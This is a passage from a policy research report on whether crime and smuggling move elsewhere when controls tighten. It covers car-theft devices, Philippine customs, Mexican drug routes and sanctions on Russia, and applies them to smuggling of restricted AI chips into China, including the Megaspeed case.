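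Some of these moves are much more likely than others. *Crime As Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976), a research report for the British Home Office, gives the example of a suburb where many people install burglar alarms. Burglars there may learn to deal with alarms or choose houses without them. They are unlikely to start robbing banks, which takes teamwork and is riskier, or robbing people in the street, which means confronting the victim. Offenders will therefore probably move mainly to crimes that serve the same purpose for similar effort and risk.

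When protection instead benefits unprotected targets nearby, as Lojack did in American cities, criminologists call the effect a diffusion of benefits.

### What the reviews count

In one of the most comprehensive reviews, Guerette and Bowers (2009) examined more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder or riskier in the setting where it happens. Only 102 of the evaluations had examined displacement or diffusion, or allowed readers to do so, and these contained 574 separate checks. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" either effect, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. The evidence was consistent with displacement in 26 percent of the checks and with diffusion in 27 percent.

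These percentages count checks rather than crimes, so they are not displacement rates. A check that found a tenth of the crimes moving next door would count the same as one that found all of them moving. Evaluations contributed between five and six checks on average, so a scheme that researchers checked more often had more influence on the result. The Center recommends using the numbers only as a general guide.

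The size of the displacement matters more, but only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare it with the reduction in crime. A guide from the same Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that displacement, when it occurs, tends to be smaller than the reduction.

A second review, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), covered police operations that concentrated on particular places. The review concluded that displacement was far from inevitable and that diffusion appeared more likely. In one part of the analysis, crime also fell in most of the areas surrounding the operations, but the reviewers could not test that pattern statistically. In its evidence map of rule-of-law research, 3ie, which funds and reviews evaluations of development programmes, rates its confidence in this review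 as low.

A failure to find displacement can also mean that researchers looked in the wrong place. Car theft records from one city won't show that a thief has moved to another city or started selling drugs. In Mexico, data from only the four states where Ford fitted trackers would have missed the thefts that moved to other states. A study that ends after a few months also can't detect methods that thieves take years to learn. A null result is most convincing when the study covered the alternative that offenders would find most attractive and lasted long enough to detect a switch.

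### A dispute over guarded streets in Buenos Aires

Two groups of researchers used the same police records from Buenos Aires and disagreed about whether car thieves had moved elsewhere. On 18 July 1994, a bomb destroyed the city's main Jewish centre and killed 85 people. A week later, the government posted police around the clock outside every Jewish and Muslim institution in Argentina. It chose these places because of terrorism, not car theft, which gave researchers an unusual chance to test how visible policing affects ordinary crime.

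*Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) uses records of car thefts in three neighbourhoods from April to December 1994. Of the 876 blocks, each a stretch of street about 100 metres long, 37 contained an institution that was guarded after an attack. The study compares how thefts changed on these blocks and on blocks more than two blocks away. The guards reduced theft by 0.081 cars per block per month, about 75 percent of the post-attack average of 0.108 on the more distant blocks. Theft did not change measurably one or two blocks from the guards.

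Even complete displacement would have been hard to see in these data. A reduction of 0.081 thefts per block on 37 blocks is only three thefts a month. If all three had moved to the 387 other blocks within two blocks of a guarded one, thefts per block there would have risen by about 7 percent. A rise that small could easily go undetected in five months of records. Di Tella and Schargrodsky acknowledge that thefts may have moved in ways they could not measure.

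An earlier draft, *Using a Terrorist Attack to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime* (2001), reached the opposite conclusion. The two economists found that theft rose by about a third on some of the blocks two away from a guard. This roughly cancelled the gain, so they concluded that the guards had no overall effect.

The two versions counted thefts differently. Victims often gave the nearest street corner as the location, and the draft counted each of these thefts once for every block that met there, which turned 748 thefts into 1,986. The published article assigned a quarter of the theft to each of the four blocks. It is unclear how much of the disagreement this explains, but evidence of displacement is not very strong if it disappears after reasonable changes to the analysis.

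Donohue, Ho and Leahy (2013) re-examined the study in a paper with the same main title, *Do Police Reduce Crime?*. They argued that nearby blocks were a poor comparison because displaced thieves would probably go there. They separated blocks within three blocks of a guard from those further away, then compared only blocks in the same neighbourhood with the same number of thefts before the attack and the same kinds of buildings, such as banks. This left 21 guarded blocks, 218 near ones and 68 far ones. Thefts rose on the near blocks, while guarded and far blocks were indistinguishable.

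| Analysis | Guarded blocks | Nearby blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2001 draft | 59 percent fewer thefts | 20 percent fewer one block away, 32 percent more two blocks away in a straight line |
| Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004 article | 75 percent fewer thefts | No measurable change one or two blocks away |
| Donohue and colleagues | No measurable change | 0.06 more thefts per block per month within three blocks |

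The increase that Donohue and colleagues found is too large to be displacement alone. It amounts to about 13 extra thefts a month on the near blocks, yet by the 2004 estimate the guards prevented only three a month. The researchers suggest that police may also have had fewer officers for the surrounding streets, and that a parking ban outside the institutions may have pushed cars onto those streets. They use "displacement" loosely, for any increase close to the guards.

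Donohue and colleagues' finding of no deterrence is also weak. Most of the guarded blocks had no recorded thefts before the attack, so theft there could hardly fall. In one of the three neighbourhoods, only six far blocks remained. They say the data do not support firm conclusions, and they present their analysis mainly as a reason to doubt the original one. The records show that guarded blocks became safer than the streets around them, but not how much of the difference came from prevention and how much from thieves moving to nearby streets.

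### Steering locks on new cars or on every car

Britain and West Germany offer a clearer comparison, because Britain introduced steering column locks only on new cars, while West Germany required them on all cars. The lock stops the wheel from turning once the driver removes the key. Britain's carmakers agreed with the Home Office to fit one to every new car from January 1971, at about £10 each. West Germany required locks on new vehicles from July 1961 and gave owners of older ones until June 1962 to install them.

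Mayhew and colleagues tested the British locks by examining about 40 recent thefts from each of London's 23 main police divisions in 1969 and again in 1973. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9 percent of stolen cars in 1969 and 5.1 percent in 1973, although their share of cars on the road had risen slightly. The agreement did not cover motorcycles or commercial vehicles, and new ones made up a larger share of thefts of each type in 1973 than in 1969, so the locks probably caused most of the change for cars. The risk of theft fell to about a third of its earlier level for new cars and nearly doubled for older ones.

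Displacement can't explain all of the increase for older cars, because the figures imply that the average car's risk rose by about half between the two years. Without the locks, the average risk would still have risen by half if every theft they prevented had moved to an older car, and would have nearly doubled if none had. Other serious crime in London rose by only 22 percent between 1970 and 1974, which makes a near doubling of car theft less likely, so at least some of the thefts probably did move.

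Mayhew and colleagues expected displacement to fade as older cars left the roads. In 1973 about 37 percent of London's cars had locks, and thieves took one in 32 of those without. They expected 81 percent of cars to have locks by 1980. To keep stealing as many unprotected cars, thieves would then have had to take one in 13 of them, a risk that owners and insurers seemed unlikely to accept.

The improvement was slower and smaller than this suggests. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, found no fall in the rate of vehicle theft in England and Wales after the agreement. Vehicle theft did level off in the 1980s, rising by about a fifth over the decade, while theft from vehicles doubled. A growing share of stolen vehicles was never recovered, which suggests the locks discouraged joyriders more than people who stole cars for profit. *Reducing criminal opportunity*,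 a later UK Home Office report, says the locks "checked rather than halted" the rise in crime.

West Germany, which protected every car at once, had a better result than Britain, though the improvement was much smaller than first reported. Mayhew and colleagues reported that car theft fell by 62 percent between 1960 and 1963. Webb later found that the statistics were not comparable, because the German police had included motorcycles before 1963 but not afterwards. Thefts of all motor vehicles fell by 20 percent over those years. Nobody knows the immediate effect on cars alone, but their theft rate kept falling for most of the next two decades, even as theft from cars grew rapidly.

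German thieves could also steal mopeds instead of cars. The law did not cover mopeds with a top speed below 25 km per hour, and a lock did little to stop someone from wheeling or lifting a larger one away. Thefts of mopeds and motorcycles overtook thefts of cars by 1973 and made up 70 percent of vehicle thefts by 1980. Webb treats this as evidence that some thieves switched to mopeds, but it is hard to tell how many because there are no separate figures before 1963.

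In 1980 West Germany began fining motorcyclists who rode without a helmet, so police could easily spot a thief who had not brought one. Motorcycle theft fell by more than 60 percent, and thefts of cars and bicycles did not rise in response. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989) suggest that neither offered opportunistic thieves a similar mix of risk, effort and reward. By then a car was hard to drive away without its key, and a bicycle is a poor substitute for a motorcycle.

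### Engine immobilisers and the older cars

In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring electronic immobilisers in new cars from October 1998, and manufacturers began preparing early. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998.

van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, studied what happened to thefts of 24 popular models between 1995 and 2008. Each of their 3,597 observations was the theft rate for cars of one model and age in one year, such as six-year-old Honda Civics in 2001. Different models received immobilisers in different years, from 1995 to 1998. The study could therefore separate the effect of the device from the effects of a car's age, its model and nationwide changes in crime. It also tested whether theft of older cars rose once cars with immobilisers were on the market.

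Thieves could often tell which cars lacked an immobiliser, even though the device was invisible from outside. Dutch licence plates show roughly when a car was new, and some older models never had an immobiliser as standard. The last cars built without one were stolen less often than earlier ones, perhaps because thieves mistook them for protected cars.

The main estimates were −0.46 for cars with immobilisers and +0.26 for older cars, both compared with similar cars before the device arrived. The model uses logarithms, so these estimates need the same conversion as in the Mexican study. After conversion, they amount to a 37 percent fall in theft of protected cars and a 30 percent rise in theft of older ones. Van Ours and Vollaard read the unconverted estimates as percentages, giving a net reduction in theft of 46 percent. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the overall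 reduction at 40 percent.

A reduction of this size applies once nearly every car has an immobiliser. While many older cars remain, the increase in their thefts offsets much of the gain. If all cars begin with the same risk, the converted estimates imply these changes in total theft:

| Share of cars with immobilisers | Change in total theft |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | −4 percent |
| 75 percent | −20 percent |
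| 100 percent | −37 percent |

The calculation is rough because it assumes the risk to older cars stays the same as their number falls. The increase for older cars is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two-thirds. But the Home Office found a similar pattern when it compared countries that adopted immobilisers at different speeds. According to a summary by Russell Webster, the devices had a limited effect at first, as thieves switched to unprotected older cars, and theft fell sharply once most cars had them.

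Replacing nearly all the cars on Dutch roads takes about 25 years, but Van Ours and Vollaard point out that professional thieves who wanted recent models to sell ran out of nearly new cars without immobilisers within a few years. Joyriders could keep stealing older cars for much longer.

Professionals were also harder to deter, however. Immobilisers reduced theft about twice as much for small, cheap cars as for larger ones, and the estimated effect on executive cars was too small to distinguish from zero. About ten years after immobilisers appeared, thieves found a way to disable them, but this took preparation and technical knowledge that casual thieves usually lacked.

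There is little sign that thieves switched to motorcycles, since Dutch motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995. This evidence is weak because motorcycle theft might have fallen faster without displacement, and van Ours and Vollaard did not investigate further. The rule still seems to have been worth its cost. Carmakers had to fit an estimated 34 immobilisers at 50 euros each to prevent one theft, or 1,700 euros in total. Other studies estimate the average harm from a vehicle theft at 5,000 to 12,000 euros.

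Governments can shorten the transition by making protection compulsory or by extending it to existing products. By 2010 almost 90 percent of Dutch cars had an immobiliser, compared with about a third in the United States, which did not require them. Parts of Australia and Canada also required the devices in cars already on the road. Farrell and Brown (2015) report that in both Australia and Canada, car theft fell earlier in the regions that introduced immobilisers earlier.

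## Does smuggling change routes when border enforcement tightens?

Smugglers often change routes, and organised trade seems to move more readily than most street crime. When the Philippines extended customs inspections to small shipments in 1990, duty-free zones appear to have gained more trade than the newly inspected channel lost. Mexican drug traffickers took other roads after local crackdowns. Since 2022, many banned Western goods have reached Russia through third countries, but Russia's total imports of the banned products fell by about a quarter. A new route can therefore carry less than the old one, or cost the buyer more.

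### New inspections in the Philippines

Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied importers who were avoiding customs duty. The Philippine government had hired private firms to inspect goods before they left the exporting country. From late 1989 the inspections covered imports from nine Asian economies, including Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Shipments with a declared value below $5,000 were exempt, and smugglers exploited this. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, both times without warning.

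Imports from the rest of the world needed no such inspection, so Yang could use them as a comparison. The data covered every shipment that went through formal customs. Two kinds of shipment changed most, as shares of the value of all imports from each group:

| Type of shipment | Nine economies, before | Nine economies, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
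| Declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Sent to export processing zones | 4.9% | 9.1% | 5.2% | 5.7% |

Export processing zones are areas where licensed manufacturers can import materials without paying duty. Goods going to the zones were also exempt from the inspections. Local informants told Yang that some of these goods ended up on the domestic market.

After allowing for differences between countries and products, Yang estimated that the newly inspected shipments' share of all imports from the nine economies fell by 1.6 percentage points, while the zones' share rose by 2.7 points. Over the 15 months after the reform, those changes amounted to a loss of about $111 million for the newly inspected shipments and a gain of about $187 million for the zones. Hardly any imports moved to shipments below the new $500 limit.

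Taken literally, these figures give a displacement rate of almost 170 percent. But the margin of error is wide enough that the combined use of all the channels could have fallen by about 1.2 percent of imports or risen by as much as 3.6 percent, so Yang concludes only that the data are consistent with no change. Yang also couldn't observe smuggling that bypassed customs, which would add to the displacement.

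Some of the shift may have been lawful. A manufacturer that had been evading duty on its materials could move its factory into a zone, where it would no longer owe the duty. The government would lose the revenue either way. Similarly, a Chinese company can replace smuggled chips with rented ones and keep the computing power.

The reform cost the government an estimated $36.8 million. The government collected $21.9 million more in duty on the newly inspected shipments but paid $28 million for the extra inspections, so it would have lost about $6 million even if nobody had switched. Switching accounted for the rest, because importers avoided $33.3 million in duty by using the zones, while the government saved only about $2.7 million in fees for inspections that were no longer needed.

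### Who can afford to switch

Yang explains the switch by the costs of each method. A smuggler pays fixed costs, such as setting up a front company, only once, however much they smuggle. Variable costs, which include the risk of being caught, rise with the amount smuggled. Using the zones probably had a high fixed cost, because only authorised firms could import there, but each shipment was then cheap and attracted little attention. Small shipments took little to set up but needed extra packaging and paperwork every time.

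In simplified notation, a smuggler's profit from either method is:

profit = Ts − cs² − F

T is the duty the importer would owe if it smuggled nothing, s is the share of its goods that it smuggles, c measures how quickly the variable costs rise, and F is the fixed cost. The most profitable share is s = T ÷ 2c, which gives a profit of T² ÷ 4c − F. Because T is squared, the gain from a method with low variable costs grows quickly with the size of the business, while the fixed cost stays the same.

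Suppose small shipments have no fixed cost and a c of $100,000, while the zones have a fixed cost of $25,000 and a c of $62,500. An importer that owes $100,000 in duty does best with small shipments, avoiding half of the duty for a profit of $25,000. Then new inspections double c for small shipments to $200,000. The importer can now make at most $12,500 from them but $15,000 in a zone, so it switches. The displacement rate can exceed 100 percent because each additional shipment through the zone costs so little that the importer avoids more duty than before, $80,000 instead of $50,000.

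An importer that owes $50,000 would lose $15,000 by moving to a zone, so it keeps using small shipments. The duty it avoids falls by half, from $12,500 to $6,250. The same inspections reduce smuggling by the smaller business and increase it by the larger one. With these numbers, moving to a zone saves more than using small shipments for any importer that owes more than about $95,000.

As the model predicts, Yang found that displacement was greatest for products with high duties and large import volumes. For a product group with an average volume of imports, a duty rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with an additional 1.6 percent of imports moving to the zones. This also helps to answer two objections. If importers had only wanted to avoid inspection delays, the duty rate should not have mattered. Nor should it have mattered if companies from the nine economies happened to be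 building more factories in the zones, unless they favoured products with high duties. The test is indirect, however, because Yang had import volumes for 21 broad product groups and not for individual importers.

The fixed cost of switching to a new smuggling method slows displacement only until someone pays it. Yang suggests that organised groups are especially likely to switch to methods that are expensive to set up, because they have more money to invest. If the same holds for AI chips, location checks would discourage small vendors who sell a few dozen chips a month more than they would discourage companies that order thousands.

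### Crackdowns and drug routes in Mexico

Mexico's government began a large campaign against drug trafficking in December 2006, under President Felipe Calderón of the National Action Party (PAN). Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied where the drugs went when one town became harder to pass through. Mayors appoint the local police chief, and PAN mayors were more likely to ask Calderón's government for help and cooperate with federal forces.

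Dell looked at elections in 2007 and 2008 that a PAN candidate won or lost by five percentage points or less, because chance plays a large part in who wins such close races. Comparing all towns with and without PAN mayors would be misleading, since voters may have chosen the party where trafficking was already getting worse. The 70 municipalities where the party narrowly won were similar to the 82 where it narrowly lost on all 25 characteristics that Dell checked, including income, population and distance from the United States. Arrests of senior traffickers were rare, but about twice as common after the narrow wins than after the narrow losses.

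Dell built a model of the Mexican road network to predict where traffickers would go. In the model, each drug-producing municipality sends its drugs by the shortest route to a US border crossing or a major port. When a narrowly elected PAN mayor takes office, the model closes that mayor's municipality and recalculates the routes. Some places then gain a predicted route even though their own politics have not changed.

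Dell then checked the predictions against government records of drug seizures, which the basic model had not used. In an average month, the authorities seized Mexican-produced drugs in 5.4 percent of the municipalities studied. When a municipality gained a predicted route, its chance of a seizure rose to 7 percent, and the value of the drugs seized rose by about 18 percent.

More seizures could mean more searching rather than more drugs. Dell tested this with cocaine, which comes from South America and generally travels through different parts of Mexico. If the police on the new routes had been searching harder, they should have found more cocaine too, but cocaine seizures did not noticeably change. The results were similar when Dell excluded municipalities next to a crackdown, where federal forces might have been active. Dell also ran 1,000 trials that closed randomly chosen municipalities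 instead, and the predicted routes rarely matched the seizures.

The 18 percent figure is less reliable than the rise in the chance of a seizure. Dell took the logarithm of each month's seizures in dollars and counted months without seizures as zero, which makes the result depend on the unit of currency. In cents, the same data would give about 28 percent. The increase in value was also no longer statistically significant when Dell included elections up to 2010.

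Neither figure is a displacement rate, because Dell could not calculate how much trafficking moved and how much stopped. Nobody knows the quantity of drugs that travelled on each road before the crackdowns, or what share the police seized. The study shows that traffickers changed routes predictably, a narrower finding than Yang's estimate of how much trade moved from one channel to another.

Dell nevertheless thinks the campaign is unlikely to have greatly reduced the supply of drugs for long. Mexican heroin gained a larger share of the US market during those years. Dell also cites Kuziemko and Levitt's study of the United States, which found that a fifteenfold rise in the number of people imprisoned for drug offences between 1980 and 2000 raised cocaine prices by only 5 to 15 percent. Demand for cocaine falls by about half a percent for each 1 percent rise in price, so consumption probably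 fell by no more than 2.5 to 7.5 percent.

The crackdowns also led to many more killings, a harm that drug supply figures don't measure. Municipalities where the PAN narrowly won had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 people than those where it narrowly lost. Dell's evidence suggests that rival groups were fighting over territory after arrests had weakened the traffickers who controlled it. Killings also increased along the new routes, but Dell roughly calculates that the effect there was about one-thirtieth as large.

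### Banned goods on their way to Russia

Western controls on exports to Russia resemble the controls on AI chips more closely than either of these cases does. The banned goods include semiconductors, the buyers are companies and a state, and most of the resale happens outside the countries imposing the controls. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, those countries banned exports of goods that had made up 36 percent of Russia's imports by value.

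Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, used Russian customs records to follow these goods until the end of 2023. Their list of bans covered 35 countries and about 6,000 detailed product codes. Because the countries banned different products at different times, the researchers could compare banned with permitted imports of the same product, and banned with permitted products from the same country.

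Russia's direct imports of the banned goods fell by an average of 55 percent compared with permitted ones, and the fall reached 72 percent by the end of 2023. Over the same period, its imports of the banned products from countries on better terms with it, such as China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, more than doubled. The customs records list both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made, which makes it possible to tell rerouted goods from local replacements. Almost all of the increase was rerouting, and about two-thirds of it was goods made in the countries that had imposed bans.

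*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) used trade data from other countries and also found that direct shipments from the European Union fell sharply, while China, India, Turkey and some countries around the Caspian Sea exported more of the same kinds of goods.

Rerouting replaced only part of the lost imports. Egorov and colleagues estimate that total imports of the banned products, from all countries, fell by 27 percent compared with other products. A second method, based on when each product was first banned, gave a fall of 18 percent. The researchers conclude that rerouting and local replacements made up for about half of the loss.

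The estimate that rerouting replaced half of the lost trade is rough, because the 55 percent fall applies only to banned trade, while the 27 percent fall applies to all imports of the same products, including those from countries that never banned them. The banned trade was about 45 percent of the total by value, so losing 55 percent of it would reduce the total by a quarter even without any rerouting. The estimates are averages across products, so this calculation doesn't prove them wrong, but it makes the share that rerouting replaced uncertain. A simpler measure is the monthly total for imports of the banned products, which fell from a peak of $24 billion before the war to $14 billion in March 2022, then recovered to about $18 billion in 2023. The recovery reversed 40 percent of the initial fall, although the war also affected trade in other ways.

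Russian companies that had imported banned goods before the war lost about 14 percent of their revenue compared with similar companies. The loss was nearly 18 percent in science and technology. Competitors did not make up for the lost output, so the goods that arrived by other routes evidently did not fully replace the lost imports.

### Electronics and weapons parts

The controls worked less well for the goods that Russia's military needed most. Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of parts that Ukrainian intelligence had identified in Russian weapons. Imports of semiconductors and related products roughly doubled from their 2021 value, mostly through countries that had not made them. In *Working Around Sanctions*, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that countries that had not imposed sanctions fully replaced the lost supply for two-thirds of strategic products, but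 for only a third of sanctioned products overall. In a separate analysis, they found that Russian imports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, rose by 40 percent between 2021 and 2023, from $37.8 billion to $52.9 billion.

The war raised Russia's demand for these goods, so these increases could have happened even if the controls restricted supply. If Russia wanted three times as many semiconductors as in 2021 and obtained twice as many, it would still have a third fewer than it wanted. But nobody has measured how much demand grew, and Egorov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effect of higher demand from the effect of the bans.

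Newer figures are more favourable to the controls. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, follow 50 types of goods that Western governments consider critical to the war, including integrated circuits, radio equipment and machine tools. They report that the value of Russia's imports of these goods has been less than half its earlier level for an extended period. China's share has risen from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent. According to an earlier edition of the tracker (KSE Institute, 2026), the quantity has probably fallen even more than the value.

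China's share of Russia's imports can rise even when total supply falls sharply. China provided 39 percent of Russia's imported parts for radar, transmission and display equipment before the war and 81 percent in 2025, yet the value of China's exports of these parts to Russia fell by more than half. Russia's total imports of them must therefore have fallen by more than three-quarters. For static converters, which are used in power supplies, Chinese goods replaced nearly everything that the sanctioning countries had sold. Hong Kong took over the trade in processors and some other integrated circuits, so Russia may still be receiving Western-designed products by a different route.

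The estimates are hard to reconcile. The KSE Institute, where Risinger and Hilgenstock work, had earlier found that Russia's imports of such battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only 10 percent below their pre-sanctions level, according to The Moscow Times' *What We Trade in the Shadows* (2024). The newer tracker also finds that machine tools were the only group whose imports grew, whereas Egorov and colleagues found that semiconductor imports had doubled. The estimates cover different periods and products and use different records. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, so the tracker depends on what other countries report selling to it, and some of them have reason to hide those sales. Reported exports could therefore fall partly because these countries report fewer of their sales.

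### What the detour costs

A longer route can make goods more expensive even if the buyer eventually gets them. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much for the critical goods as China's other customers did, a premium of about 300 percent. This premium already existed in 2021 but grew as Russia came to depend on Chinese suppliers. Russia's premium over world prices across all its suppliers, however, was below 50 percent for most of the war and seems to have fallen recently. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers combine very different products, and the researchers do not claim that the controls caused the premium.

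Other studies disagree about prices. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that Russia's import prices rose by 15.7 percent between the first and second quarters of 2022, even though its new suppliers were cheaper. Egorov and colleagues found that the price per kilogram of banned products did not rise compared with that of other products. Both results could mean that the controls led Russian companies to buy lower-quality goods rather than pay higher prices.

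How much a higher price reduces supply depends on the buyer. A company with a fixed budget could buy two-thirds as much at a premium of 50 percent, and only a quarter as much at 300 percent. A government at war may pay the premium rather than buy less. Russia bought more machine tools than before the controls, even though the Chinese premium on them reached almost 300 percent. The controls still cost Russia money, but they didn't keep the tools out.

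Russia has also had to pay for longer routes as a seller. Oil from the Russian ports that used to supply Europe now goes mainly to India and sells at a discount. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, reports that more detailed studies attribute the discount to the longer voyages and the remaining buyers' stronger bargaining position. China and India together take nearly 60 percent of Russia's oil exports, so they can demand lower prices. A smuggler who loses most routes may face the same problem, because the few remaining intermediaries can charge more.

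Published estimates of the price of smuggled AI chips range from barely above the manufacturer's price to twice that price. Russian buyers have paid far higher markups for Chinese machine tools, so Chinese chip buyers with enough money might also pay for a longer smuggling route.

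## Where has the trade in restricted AI chips moved so far?

Chinese companies have more ways to obtain restricted computing power than in 2022. Smugglers still bring chips into the country, but companies also rent chips abroad, buy H200s under US licences and order weaker chips they can import legally. The largest new source is a stock of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Going by Epoch AI's median estimate, those chips have almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The Chinese government is keeping most of them out of the mainland.

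Compulsory location checks can't have caused any of these changes. Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds only on 30 November 2026, and the Chip Security Act is not yet law. The changes show how buyers have reacted to earlier controls, and sometimes to decisions in Beijing. Demand for AI chips was also growing throughout, so a change that followed a new rule may not have resulted from it.

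### Smuggled chips in public records

In 2024 C4ADS worked with the New York Times to search more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents for restricted chips and the servers that might contain them. The buyers they identified included large state-affiliated universities and laboratories, and some organisations that the US government had blacklisted for helping China's military modernise.

*Covert Compute*, a September 2026 report by Kondi, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also used Chinese government records to show that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.

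These numbers are small. The universities paid an average of about $30,000 per chip, and at that price the 50 shipments would have contained about 440 chips, or roughly one eight-chip server each. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade, because they include only chips named in the available documents. They prove that the trade exists, but not how large it is.

Individual entries also do not prove that a chip was smuggled. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists examples from the university records. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract for four A100s, which the United States has restricted since October 2022. Shanghai Maritime University asked for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards but had not yet chosen a supplier, so that entry shows demand, not a delivery. The records also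 do not show when a chip entered China. Nvidia sold A800s there legally until October 2023, and a supplier could still be reselling that stock.

The university purchases don't look like displacement. C4ADS had found the same kind of buyer in 2024, so the newer records show that an old channel stayed in use through several rounds of controls. The shipment total is just as hard to interpret as displacement, because a single figure for three years can't show whether trade moved from one country to another after a particular rule.

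### The prosecutions

The criminal cases involve far more hardware. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors accused them of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, almost 190 times the value of the 50 shipments that C4ADS traced. The same case also led to the allegation about replica servers.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant, whom PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes as a Chinese electronics executive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses the executive of conspiring with two of the men charged in March, partly on behalf of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and its customers. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three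 on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors also allege that some customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that one of the executive's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. One of the two earlier defendants is awaiting trial, so no court has yet tested the main allegations.

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to a government statement quoted in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Texas announced that a company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

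Singapore has brought its own charges, but for fraud. The country's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) explains in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* that Singapore does not enforce export controls that other countries impose unilaterally. Its police therefore investigate whether buyers lied to their suppliers. In November 2026 a company director became the fifth person charged in one such case. The other four face charges of fraud, along with money laundering or fraudulent trading (Tan, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, 2026). The director's 41 charges concern 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). If each server held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips.

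The size of these cases could mean that smuggling has moved from small vendors to large orders. In 2024, Grunewald and Fist considered small vendors the more likely pathway, but Epoch AI notes that evidence of large-scale diversion by cloud companies has accumulated since then. Tighter enforcement could have caused such a shift, because a large operation can better afford the fixed costs of a new method, as Yang found among importers in the Philippines. But investigators also look for big cases first. They often need years to build one, and much of the alleged conduct came before the enforcement that exposed it, so the cases are weaker evidence of where the trade has moved since.

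### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power from its own data centres. It was formerly 7Road International, which Tom's Hardware describes as a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. Kondi cites reports by Bloomberg and the New York Times that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, importing $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. Kondi also finds that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. The imports were mostly not secret, and the $4.6 billion is not an estimate of how much the company diverted.

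The main reason for suspicion is that, according to Epoch AI's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the company seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. The difference could mean that chips had gone to China, or that they were in storage or at a site the reporters didn't know about.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore opened a separate inquiry in February 2025. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company. US agents and Singaporean officials jointly checked Megaspeed in June, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026), and Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The US Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation.

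Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that there was insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The conclusion does not clear her or the company, and inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Koh (2026) reports in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* that Singapore had asked for information about Supermicro in 2025 and received little help.

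In a statement reported by Evertiq, Megaspeed said that it treated export controls "extremely seriously" and had been helping American officials. It has also hired US lawyers to count all its GPUs. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But he also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company after inspections gave the impression that its staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Five days later, prosecutors alleged that the Chinese executive had diverted servers on Megaspeed's behalf. The three defendants are all individuals, and the allegation remains unproven.

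Enforcement almost certainly contributed to Nvidia's decision, which came a month after Commerce asked for its records. What happened to Megaspeed's customers is much less clear. If Chinese companies were renting its chips, they could have gone to another cloud company, and if some of the chips were going to China, another buyer could have taken over the orders. Nobody has published an account of either happening.

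### Renting chips in other countries

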